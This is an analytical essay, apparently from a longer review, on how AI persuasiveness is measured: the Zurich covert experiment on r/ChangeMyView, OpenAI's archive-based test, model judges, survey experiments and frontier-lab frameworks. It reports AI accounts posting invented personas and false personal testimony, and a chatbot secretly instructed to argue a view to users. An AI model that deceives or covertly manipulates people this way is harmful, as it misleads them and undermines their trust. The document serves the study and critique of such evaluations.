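The comparison with experts answers part of Munger's objection, so his conclusion that the 99th-percentile claim is "completely meaningless" goes too far. People who have won 30 deltas know how to argue on the forum and often try to. But their rates still average over a year of comments, including careless ones. The team also doesn't say whether it counted only direct replies for the experts, as it did for the baseline. If it counted all comments, the experts' rates are too low, because most comments deep in a thread had little chance of earning a delta.

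Whether to adjust for effort depends on the question. Someone worried about AI accounts flooding a forum should not adjust for effort, because tireless writing is part of what makes such accounts effective. The adjustment is needed to find out whether AI argues better than a person who is trying hard. In Hackenburg and colleagues' randomised comparison of AI and expert persuaders, coached experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. So at least in that setting, speed and volume account for much of the AI's advantage.

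### Early replies and automated posters

The accounts usually replied within about 15 minutes, which may have helped them because early challengers tend to win more deltas. The team says its results held when it controlled for the time between each post and comment, but it gives no figures. Elapsed time is also only a rough guide to how many replies came before a comment, since a popular post may have 20 replies after 15 minutes and another may have none.

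Timing is still unlikely to explain the whole gap. Tan and colleagues found that the first two challengers were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. Tripling the human baseline to match gives 0.081, only half the published rate for generic replies. Tripling also overstates the advantage of replying early, because the baseline already includes people who did.

But 0.081 is also the worst-case rate for personalised replies. If timing, effort or both tripled a challenger's chances, and the worst case for discarded posts also held, the gap would disappear. No single objection accounts for the result, but the published figures can't rule out that several together do.

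Alpert and Adams (2025) argue in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* that the Zurich accounts may have been persuading other AI systems, because Reddit hosts so much AI-generated content. They don't estimate how many posts on r/ChangeMyView come from AI. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, but the Zurich accounts show how easily it can go unnoticed.

Automated posters could explain the gap only if they favoured AI replies over human ones, because otherwise they would raise the human baseline too. Even if automated posters always rewarded the AI reply and never a human one, while human posters rewarded both at the baseline rate, about 15% of the posts would have to be automated to produce the generic rate (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.027 = 0.17). That seems high for a moderated forum, but a smaller share could have added a few percentage points.

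The human baseline may also include AI text. *I understand your perspective* (2026), a study of how language models persuade, uses r/ChangeMyView comments from before 2016 to ensure that people wrote them. Nobody can be certain of that for comments from 2024 and 2025. If some members used chatbots to improve their replies, the baseline is higher than it would be for unaided people, and the Zurich study understates the AI's lead.

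### Argument or false testimony

The AI accounts could also invent life stories to suit their arguments, which honest challengers can't do. The software developer Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes a prompt from the study's planning documents that forbade lying about "facts and real events" but allowed the model to "make up a persona" and describe that persona's past experiences. He questions whether the study compared AI with humans at all, since it may instead have compared debaters who could fabricate their experiences with debaters who mostly told the truth.

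In one comment that Willison reproduces, an account posing as a centrist with a Hispanic wife said that nearly everyone in her family, most of them legal immigrants, wanted tight immigration control. The comment used this invented family as evidence. Another account, quoted by 404 Media, cited its supposed work at a domestic violence shelter to argue that a "men vs women" narrative hurts vulnerable people.

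Such claims were common in the released comments, according to the labels that Jaidka and Ahmed obtained from the language model Llama 3.3 70B.

| Feature of the comment | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees with the OP or corrects them | 1,429 | 93.3% |
| Cites an outside source, such as a law or a study | 1,146 | 74.8% |
| Claims personal experience as authority | 991 | 64.7% |
| Refers to an identity of the person addressed | 707 | 46.1% |
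| Adopts an identity in the first person | 657 | 42.9% |
| Claims formal credentials | 59 | 3.9% |

Any personal experience an AI account claims is false, so on these figures almost two-thirds of the comments contained false testimony. The figure for experience is less certain than the one for identity. Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of the identity labels themselves and found no systematic errors, but for the experience labels they relied on an earlier study that had validated the same scheme on similar material. Neither figure covers false claims about the world, because Jaidka and Ahmed counted references to outside sources without checking their accuracy.

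The invented identities were probably not limited to the personalised condition, although The Decoder suggests they were part of it. If each kind of reply made up about a third of the released comments, personalised replies alone could not account for the 43% that adopted an identity or the 65% that claimed experience, so at least one other kind must have used invented experiences too. The small difference between personalised and generic replies is therefore weak evidence of whether fabrication worked.

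Could false testimony explain the AI's entire lead? Across the three groups, about 14.6% of replies to the analysed posts won a delta. Suppose that the replies without any claim of experience, about 35% of the total, did no better than the human baseline of 2.7%. The other 65% would then need a delta rate of about 21% to produce the overall figure:

0.35 × 0.027 + 0.65 × 0.21 ≈ 0.146

A rate of 21% is high but plausible, given that the personalised replies as a group reached 18%. The published results are also consistent with replies doing equally well with and without invented experiences.

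The release can't be used to settle the question, because it doesn't link comments to conditions or to the models that wrote them. Jaidka and Ahmed studied what the comments contained and did not test which features won deltas. They also based their description of human commenters on other studies of the forum, in which most comments made no claim to authority. They consider a comparison with human comments from the same threads a priority for future work.

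Matching each released comment to its deltas would help, but it still wouldn't isolate the effect of false testimony. The planned prompt instructed the model to adapt its strategy to the tone of the original poster's opinion, so the model may have used personal stories mainly with people who were likely to be moved by them, or on topics where stories persuade.

An OP who gave a delta to one of these comments may have sincerely changed their mind, and that counts as persuasion whether or not the story was true. An estimate of what a dishonest operator could do with AI should therefore include the effect of false testimony. But because of the false testimony, the delta rates can't show that the models reasoned or argued better than people, or that an AI that identified itself would have been as successful. To separate the effect of the arguments from that of the stories, the team would have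 had to bar the models from inventing personal histories in a randomly chosen subset of replies.

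## Forum archives as tests of AI persuasiveness

Researchers can also test AI models on r/ChangeMyView without posting there. They take old discussions, have a model reply to the original posts offline, and ask someone else to judge the replies. This deceives nobody on the forum, and a company can repeat it with every new model. It also removes some confounders of a live thread, because the judges read every reply and needn't know when it arrived or how many deltas its writer has won. But the original poster never sees the model's reply and so can't award it a delta, which means the test only measures what a third party thinks of the argument.

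### OpenAI's ChangeMyView test

OpenAI (2025) described a test of this kind in the system card for its model o3-mini, a report on the model's abilities and risks that came out in January 2025. The test had five steps:

1. Collect existing posts from the forum. In one example, the OP argued that guests should take off their shoes by default when visiting someone's house.
2. Collect "persuasive human responses" as a baseline.
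3. Prompt models to write replies that try to persuade the OP.
4. Show human evaluators a post with either a human reply or an AI reply, and have them grade its persuasiveness from 1 to 5 using a rubric.
5. Gather 3,000 of these grades and compare the two kinds of reply.

OpenAI expressed the comparison as a percentile:

percentile = probability that a random model reply gets a higher grade than a random human reply

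GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI had reported the same range for GPT-4o, o1 and two related models in the o1 system card of December 2024. It saw no "clear superhuman performance", which it defined as scoring above the 95th percentile.

These scores mattered because OpenAI then tracked persuasion as one of four categories of catastrophic risk, and its rules barred it from releasing a model that still rated High in any of them after safety measures. It rated o3-mini Medium for persuasion, based on this test and three others. Two of the others used GPT-4o as the target instead of a person. In one, a version of o3-mini without the final safety training played a con artist, and GPT-4o played someone who had just received $100. GPT-4o paid something in 79% of the conversations but handed over 9% of the money, so o3-mini looks far more persuasive by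 the first measure than by the second.

OpenAI doesn't explain what made the human replies "persuasive". If they had all won deltas, the models were beating a select group, since only about 3.5% of challengers' debates end in a delta. OpenAI also doesn't describe the evaluators or report whether any of them shared the OP's view. An evaluator who already thinks guests can keep their shoes on may give a high grade to an argument for that view without having changed their mind.

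The percentile also ranks single replies, so it isn't comparable with the Zurich team's percentiles, which ranked people by their delta rates. Because a person's replies vary in quality, someone who is slightly better than everyone else on average would top the Zurich ranking but might win only 60% of the comparisons between single replies.

### What it means to beat 80% of replies

A percentile uses only the order of the grades. Suppose that evaluators grade human and model replies as follows, and that replies with higher grades really are slightly more likely to change the OP's mind:

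| Grade | Share of human replies | Share of model replies | Chance of changing the OP's mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 2% |
| 3 | 40% | 30% | 3% |
| 4 | 10% | 60% | 4% |
| 5 | 0% | 10% | 5% |

A random model reply gets a higher grade than a random human reply 79% of the time (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 1). Another 18% of comparisons are ties, and counting each as half a win raises the model's percentile from 79 to 88. OpenAI doesn't explain how it treated ties, and in this example that choice alone moves the score across most of the range it reported.

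Yet the model's replies change the views of only 3.8% of the OPs who read them, compared with 2.6% for the human replies. The model's percentile would be the same if every chance in the last column were zero and its replies changed no minds, or if every chance were ten times as high.

OpenAI could have checked whether its evaluators' grades reflect what persuades OPs by having the evaluators grade human replies that had won deltas and human replies that hadn't. Clearly higher grades for the winning replies would be some evidence that they do. The archive contains everything needed for this check, but OpenAI didn't report one.

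### What readers prefer and what posters rewarded

Some evidence suggests that readers and OPs value different things. For *I understand your perspective*, the researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo and two small open models posts from Tan and colleagues' archive, followed by the line "You have one chance to change my view." For 100 posts, they showed crowdworkers a GPT-3.5-turbo reply beside a human comment that had won a delta, and asked which was more likely to change the OP's view. Three people judged each pair, and the majority chose the AI reply in 83 cases.

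GPT-3.5-turbo is weak by later standards. If readers already prefer its replies to most of the comments that won deltas, a test based on readers' preferences can show little further improvement in newer models.

The researchers also used classifiers to detect social intentions in the text, such as sharing knowledge, showing trust or pointing to similarities. Human comments that won deltas were more likely than other comments to convey knowledge and similarity. The models' replies conveyed both less often than the winning comments did. Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust, often with the phrase "I understand your perspective", although trust was one of the rarest intentions in the winning comments. The crowdworkers therefore preferred replies from a model that made less use of the features most associated with deltas. Those features may not be what changed the OPs' minds, or the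 crowdworkers may have been rewarding courtesy or polish.

The crowdworkers may also have been reporting their own opinions. The majority agreed with 92 of the AI replies and 66 of the human ones. In 37 of the 42 cases where they agreed with just one reply in a pair, they chose that reply as the more persuasive. The researchers acknowledge that crowdworkers can only guess what would persuade someone else.

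The comparison may have been unfair to the human comments. When an original poster awarded a delta at the end of an exchange, the researchers also counted all the winner's earlier comments in that exchange as winning. The crowdworkers may therefore have read some human comments out of context, as single steps in a longer argument.

### Models as judges of who was persuaded

Replacing human raters with a language model makes the test even cheaper. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, examined whether models can identify which replies won deltas. From Tan and colleagues' archive, they took 2,262 posts on which a direct reply had won a delta without further discussion. They paired each winning reply with a random non-winning direct reply to the same post, giving 3,016 pairs. Eight models, playing the OP, read each reply separately and answered whether it had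 changed their view.

Half of the replies had won a delta, so guessing would be wrong half the time. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Someone who used GPT-5.5's answers to pick the winner of each pair, and tossed a coin when both replies got the same answer, would be right about 59% of the time. In Tan and colleagues' study, choosing the longer reply was right about 60% of the time, although they matched their pairs differently.

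The models also made very different kinds of mistakes. The table shows the share of replies that each of two models labeled persuasive, calculated from the error rates that Chen and colleagues reported.

| Judge | Replies that won a delta | Replies that did not | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual OPs | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| GLM-4.7, playing the OP | 38% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, playing the OP | 84% | 75% | 80% |
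| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as an observer | 24% | 17% | 20% |

When Gemini was prompted to play the original poster, it rated 80% of the replies persuasive. When it was prompted to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, it rated only 20% of the same replies persuasive. A persuasion rate from a model judge therefore depends heavily on the choice of model and the wording of the prompt.

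Given enough replies, even a weak judge could show which of two persuaders is better. GPT-5.5 was about 18 percentage points more likely to accept a reply that won a delta than one that didn't. If one persuader won deltas 10 percentage points more often than another, GPT-5.5's acceptance rates for the two would differ by about 1.8 points, a gap large enough to detect with thousands of replies. But this works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for both persuaders.

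Chen and colleagues found that the mistakes depend on style. OPs tended to reward replies that used words not found in the post, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the post's wording. The models also gave more weight than OPs did to appeals to credibility, such as personal experience or expertise, and less to purely emotional appeals (though very few replies were purely emotional). AI and human replies differ in style, so a model judge could favour one kind for reasons that wouldn't sway an OP. Using several model judges wouldn't solve this, because the models' judgements agreed with one another considerably more than with the OPs'.

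This may be relevant to the Zurich experiment, in which a model chose each reply from 16 drafts. If that model also overvalued credibility, it would have tended to pick drafts that cited made-up experience.

Some replies counted as losing may have changed the original poster's mind without receiving a delta, so the model is not always wrong when its judgment differs from the poster's. Chen and colleagues also point out that a poster may have been persuaded only after further exchanges with the same challenger.

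Forecasting a delta before the discussion ends is harder still. Freeborn and colleagues cut threads off at a random point and prompted two versions of the model Llama 3.1 to rate, from 1 to 10, how likely the OP was to change their mind. They converted the ratings to probabilities and calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a delta, 0 for none). Lower scores are better, and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25. They also used a small amount of data to rescale the forecasts.

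| Model | Brier score, raw | Brier score, rescaled | Skill score, raw | Skill score, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.282 | 0.236 | −0.222 | −0.022 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.312 | 0.238 | −0.350 | −0.030 |

The raw forecasts were worse than saying 50% every time. The skill score compares each model with a reference forecast that ignores the thread and always gives the overall frequency of deltas:

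skill score = 1 − (model's Brier score ÷ reference Brier score)

A negative score means the model did worse than the reference. Both models scored below zero, even after rescaling, and the larger model did no better than the smaller one.

Rescaling raised the larger model's F1 from 0.555 to 0.776, but the rescaled model may have done little more than predict a delta every time. F1 combines the share of predicted deltas that occurred with the share of actual deltas that the model predicted. The skill scores imply a reference Brier score of about 0.231, which fits a test set where about 64% of the threads ended in a delta. Predicting a delta for every thread in such a set would give an F1 of about 0.78.

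*Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) also does without the archive. One model argues for a claim, and another rates its own agreement from 1 to 5 before, during and after the conversation. By this measure, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B were about equally persuasive, and both were about 30% more effective than Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers consider this method more reliable than asking a model to judge how persuasive a text is, and they report that their results align with human assessments. The method directly tests how models influence each other, but it is a doubtful substitute for human listeners, because a model that reports its own change of view is doing much the same thing as the models that played the OP for Chen and colleagues.

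### Old threads and new threads

Tan and colleagues' archive has been public since 2016, and the discussions were on Reddit before that. AI developers train models on large amounts of public text. OpenAI (2025), for example, lists publicly available internet data and data from partners among the training sources for o3 and o4-mini. A model's training data may therefore include the post it is answering, along with the reply that won the delta and the OP's explanation of why it worked. The model could then reuse a successful argument that a human challenger had to invent.

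Chen and colleagues' results suggest that models don't readily recall who won, since a model that did would have been wrong much less often. But a model could still reuse an argument without remembering whether it had earned a delta.

A newer model has the benefit of hindsight even if it has never seen the thread. For example, if someone argued in 2014 that American courts would never legalise same-sex marriage nationwide, a model can cite the Supreme Court's 2015 decision, whereas the original challengers could only speculate.

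Evaluators can avoid both problems by using only threads that began after the model's training data ends. But AI may have written some of the supposedly human replies in recent threads. For instance, an archive covering the months of the Zurich experiment will include that team's comments unless someone has removed them.

As in the Zurich study, AI text in the baseline would make the model's lead look smaller than it is. Suppose a model's replies beat 85% of the replies people wrote and 50% of those other AI systems wrote. If AI wrote a fifth of the baseline, the model's percentile drops to 78 (0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 50). Training on the threads would probably have the opposite effect, by improving the model's replies. Since nobody knows the size of either error, evaluators can't assume they cancel out.

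Using an archive from before modern language models avoids the AI text but not the overlap with the training data.

### What the laboratories test now

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion on April 15, 2025, with the second version of its rules for dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). This version covers only risks of "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A tracked risk must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria, without specifying which ones it failed, and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

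OpenAI did not cite the weaknesses of its ChangeMyView test as a reason. But the test would have been hard to reconcile with the new standard for measurability, which requires evaluations that closely track the potential for severe harm, because it graded arguments on topics such as shoes.

OpenAI said in the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of misuse. It also said it would continue to study how persuasive its models are. The next day it published the system card for o3 and o4-mini, the first under the new framework. The card covered three tracked categories and had no persuasion test.

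Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion among the categories it set aside for further research. He had seen the inclusion of persuasion as a strength of the first version because similar frameworks at other companies lacked it.

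Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced a test of whether a model can run an influence campaign. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the method, the model uses the tools of a simulated social media platform and has to get past moderation and opposition. One scenario is a fake grassroots campaign to discourage people from voting. Anthropic uses a version of the model with less training to refuse harmful requests, so that the result reflects the model's ability rather than its willingness.

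When Anthropic later ran the test on Mythos 5.1, the model scored in the range that the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic cautioned that the test relies on simulation and appears saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between strong models. The test covers planning and execution, which grading single replies leaves out. But if no real person reads the campaign's posts, the test can't show whether they would change anyone's mind.

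Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI in September 2025, when it added "harmful manipulation" to its safety framework. The category covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". A company representative told Axios that it had developed new evaluations, including some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation as one of four risk domains, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. Google DeepMind (March 2026) described the capability threshold for manipulation as exploratory and said that its evaluations concern direct interactions between people and AI. Unlike forum archives, studies with participants can measure what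 people believe before and after they talk to a model.

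## Platform signals compared with survey experiments

Survey experiments measure every participant's opinion, including the opinions of people who would never have announced a change of mind. In one of the largest on AI persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with expert human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026.

### From recruitment to follow-up

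The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people about £12 an hour to take part in research. In the three experiments on attitudes, they answered three questions about one of ten UK policy stances before and after a typed conversation, which usually lasted about 14 minutes. Software randomly matched each participant with an AI persuader, a human persuader or the control AI, which discussed a neutral topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human, and the software blocked pasting so that nobody could use AI-written text. In September 2026, the researchers invited everyone back to answer the questions again.

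Unlike a delta, the survey result doesn't depend on who chooses to report a change of mind, and participants are very likely to read the argument because they must reply to continue. Random assignment gives AI and human persuaders similar participants, so neither can gain from picking easy topics, replying early or having a high delta total.

Survey experiments also lose far fewer cases. Between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants left before giving their final answer, whereas the Zurich team discarded 55% of its posts. In two of the four experiments, people who talked to a human were somewhat more likely to leave. To check whether this affected the comparison, the researchers calculated Lee bounds by removing the most or least favourable answers from the group with fewer dropouts until both groups had lost the same share. The AI was still more persuasive in the worst case.

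### AI against practised persuaders

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary Prolific workers to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The tournament winners in the table were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who competed over four rounds. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
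|---|---|---|
| Random Prolific workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models moved agreement by about 13 points. They wrote 294 words per reply on average, against 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted the size of the effect (R² = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit). The number of accurate claims predicted it less well.

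At six replies per conversation, a survey participant received roughly 1,800 words from the AI. The median comment from the Zurich accounts on Reddit had 226 words, and the accounts rarely commented twice in a thread. The original poster can also skim or skip a long reply. The models' main advantage in the survey may therefore matter less on a forum, and results from one setting can't simply confirm or refute results from the other.

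In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may reveal little about ordinary donations. That is fair, but donating cost participants money, unlike giving a polite answer on a survey slider.

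Earlier studies, mostly of older models, found no such lead on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the results varied much more than chance would explain. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In seven of the 12 comparisons, the AI wrote a single message instead of holding a conversation.

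In two of the comparisons, participants judged how effective a message seemed, much as OpenAI's evaluators did with forum replies. A survey experiment can therefore have the same construct validity problem as an archive test if participants rate the argument instead of reporting their own opinion.

### Paid attention, guesswork and assigned topics

Survey experiments pay participants to attend to a persuader who would normally have to win their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues also excluded participants who failed an engagement check, and they acknowledge that 14 minutes of sustained typing would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

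Participants may also raise their ratings to be helpful, because seeing the same questions twice makes the purpose easy to guess. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that effects lasting for months are hard to explain this way. When 2,782 people answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after four and a half months.

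The 1.9 points that remained months later are probably a real change of attitude. The other 11 are harder to interpret, because people may have been sincerely persuaded and then drifted back, or may have first answered to be polite and later seen no reason to do so again. The AI's lead over humans is more reliable than either effect alone, since participants had much the same reason to be polite to both. Still, they might be more polite to a partner who seems impressively well informed, just as users might award a delta to a well-written reply.

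The choice of topic is a third weakness. Assigning topics avoids the selection bias of a forum where people choose which views to post, but participants may have only a weakly held opinion on a policy they did not choose. In this study the debaters also voted for the stances they expected to argue most persuasively, so the average effect comes from topics that skilled persuaders thought they could argue well. The AI led on all ten topics, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and its lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue.

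### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Velez and colleagues tested everyday exposure and a conventional persuasive conversation in one sample, so differences between recruitment sites can't explain the gap they found between the two. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled, and those who did were somewhat more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in general.

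Participants spent four weeks getting used to the researchers' chatbot. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For 1,422 people, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work. Another 1,106 used an unmodified chatbot. The remaining 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

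The covert instruction allowed the chatbot to raise basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fit. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the topic. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics story in their daily news digest and suggested conversation topics about money, which created more openings. By the end, 60% of the covert group had encountered the topic at least once.

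In the final survey, participants answered three questions about basic income, had a chat, and answered the questions again. The chat was about autumn for everyone except the 632 people assigned to open persuasion. That single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, more than ten times the 0.034 from eight weeks of covert argument.

Low exposure explains only part of this difference. If the covert effect came entirely from the 60% of people who encountered the topic, it still averaged only about 0.057 standard deviations among them. This calculation assumes that the instruction had no effect on the other 40%, but it could have influenced what the chatbot told them about jobs or welfare.

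Velez and colleagues made a similar calculation but counted only people with whom the chatbot had argued its assigned side, since some mentions were neutral or hedged. Among those who took the final survey, being in the covert group raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 per person. This calculation also assumes that neutral mentions had no effect. By both calculations, the effect of the open conversation was still five to six times as large.

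Some of the remaining difference is presumably due to the amount of argument. The sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one. But having more covert conversations did not seem to increase the effect. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings for persuasion had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest openings, and their attitudes moved no further.

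Timing also matters, because the open group answered immediately after its conversation, while a covert participant might have met the topic weeks before answering. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those who heard the argument was 0.14. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this figure as causal, because these people happened to be discussing such subjects already.

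An earlier test on the same platform is a useful intermediate case. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which covertly argued to a random half that social media benefits mental health and gave the other half both sides. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and was no longer detectable after nine. A covert instruction can evidently persuade people if something else brings up the subject and keeps the conversation on it, though the topic and comparison group differed from those in the later test.

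The 0.36 may also be inflated, because participants had a clear idea of what the researchers were testing. They rated the open conversation 1.55 standard deviations higher than the chat about autumn for "trying to persuade" them, while the covert chatbot scored only 0.13 higher than the unmodified one. Velez and colleagues cancelled a second survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small. Nobody therefore knows how much of the 0.36 lasted. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, most of the effect did not last.

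How participants are recruited also seems to matter. When Velez and colleagues tested open conversations about basic income on Prolific before the launch, one model moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations and the other by 0.82. The effect was smaller among voters recruited by email. Differences in the conversations could explain this, but it is still a reason for caution about estimates that come only from paid survey respondents.

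This experiment measured persuasion in everyday chatbot use, but its outcome was a survey answer, not a platform signal. The covert group held 92,308 conversations during the study, and Velez and colleagues used the logs to measure exposure. They could have tested a platform signal directly by searching the same logs for people who began to argue the other side and comparing the result with those people's survey answers.

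### Attitudes, signatures and deltas

Awarding a delta is an action, so it matters whether effects on attitudes predict effects on actions. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues counted a signature only if the participant entered their name and email address on a separate website and submitted the form. AI conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. But the correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signatures was only 0.05 in the first study and 0.18 in the second.

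One study had 15 conditions and the other had eight, so the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first correlation and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second. Each condition in the first study had about 430 participants, so its signing rate could be estimated only to within four or five percentage points. Noise of that size would hide a moderate relationship.

A more convincing result is that telling the AI to supply facts about the issue changed attitudes more than other instructions did (0.20 standard deviations against 0.07 in the first study) but produced no more signatures. In the second study, this strategy ranked last of the eight for signatures, at 16.2 points, while a combination of all the strategies reached 23.7. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signatures rose mainly among those who did.

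Deltas may still be related to attitudes. Signing a petition requires motivation, and a supporter can sign without changing their mind. A delta is supposed to report a changed mind and takes almost no effort to award, so it is probably closer to a survey answer than a signature is. But given the petition results, researchers can't assume without testing that an AI model that beats another on an attitude scale will also win more deltas.

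### Why a delta rate can't be turned into points

The Zurich team's personalised replies won deltas on 18% of the posts it analysed, and the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' debating study moved agreement by 13 points out of 100. These numbers can't be put on one scale. Let d be the share of OPs who award a delta, m₁ the average change in their attitude, and m₀ the average change among everyone else. Then:

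average change = d × m₁ + (1 − d) × m₀

The Zurich study supplies d and nothing about the other two. Each row below fits a delta rate of 18%.

| Change among OPs who award a delta | Change among other OPs | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 0 | 9.0 |
| 5 points | 0 | 0.9 |
| 30 points | 10 points | 13.6 |
| 30 points | −5 points | 1.3 |

In the second row, OPs give deltas for small exceptions. In the third, many people soften their view without saying so, and in the last, those who are not persuaded hold their view slightly more strongly. Even these averages are only before-and-after changes. To get the persuasive effect, one would have to subtract the change that the other challengers would have caused anyway.

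Survey results can't be converted into delta rates either. Among people who initially opposed the stance, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. These percentages aren't delta rates because they count only people who crossed the midpoint of the scale. They include someone who moves from 48 to 52 but leave out someone who moves from 10 to 45, who has a much better reason to award a delta.

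Economists have a way to interpret yes-or-no outcomes, called the persuasion rate. It estimates the share of people who acted because of a message, among those whom it reached and who would not have acted otherwise:

persuasion rate = (yₜ − y_c) ÷ (eₜ − e_c) × 1 ÷ (1 − y₀)

Here yₜ and y_c are the shares who act in the treated and comparison groups, eₜ and e_c are the shares who see the message, and y₀ is the share who would act without it. Suppose the OP awarded anyone a delta on 35% of posts with an AI reply and 25% of similar posts without one. If 80% of OPs read the AI's reply, the persuasion rate would be (0.10 ÷ 0.80) × (1 ÷ 0.75), or about 17%.

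An estimated persuasion rate depends heavily on how many people the message reached. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric and donations, reports a rate of 0.94% if the rhetoric could have reached everyone in the places studied. If it reached a tenth of them, the rate would be about 9.45%. A rate can't be calculated from the Zurich abstract, which provides neither the share of OPs who read the replies nor data on posts without an AI reply. Even if it could, a persuasion rate for deltas would not measure how many points anyone moved.

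To convert deltas into points, researchers would need OPs to rate the exact claim in the post privately, before the first reply and again after the discussion. They would need these ratings from OPs who awarded a delta and OPs who did not, and also from OPs who received no AI reply. Even so, the conversion might hold only for similar replies. An AI that wins deltas by finding small exceptions would have a lower m₁ than one that attacks the main claim, so equal delta rates could reflect unequal effects.

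### The missing persuasion

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, concludes that AI's success at persuasion in studies has not carried over outside them, and sums up the reason in a subtitle, "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen". If AI models out-argue champion debaters, one might expect to see the consequences by now, and Tadepalli argues that the technology should be visibly working somewhere because every campaign and intelligence agency has access to it.

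Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, makes a similar case in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, arguing that persuading someone in a conversation is easy compared with getting their attention. Linch also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and guesses that AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, is between that of a typical person and a typical professional.

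Velez and colleagues' data support the point about attention. Their chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, even though the researchers tried to create openings for it. They also cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting during one week of September 2026, weeks before the midterms.

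One reply is that real-world signals are too coarse to reveal persuasion. In Velez and colleagues' own results, the covert effect was just detectable on the three-question scale. When they reduced one question to support or no support, as in a referendum, the estimate was 1 percentage point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7, which is consistent with no effect. A delta is also a yes-or-no measure, and reliably detecting a rise in the delta rate per reply from 3.5% to 4% would take roughly 23,000 replies in each of two randomly assigned groups.

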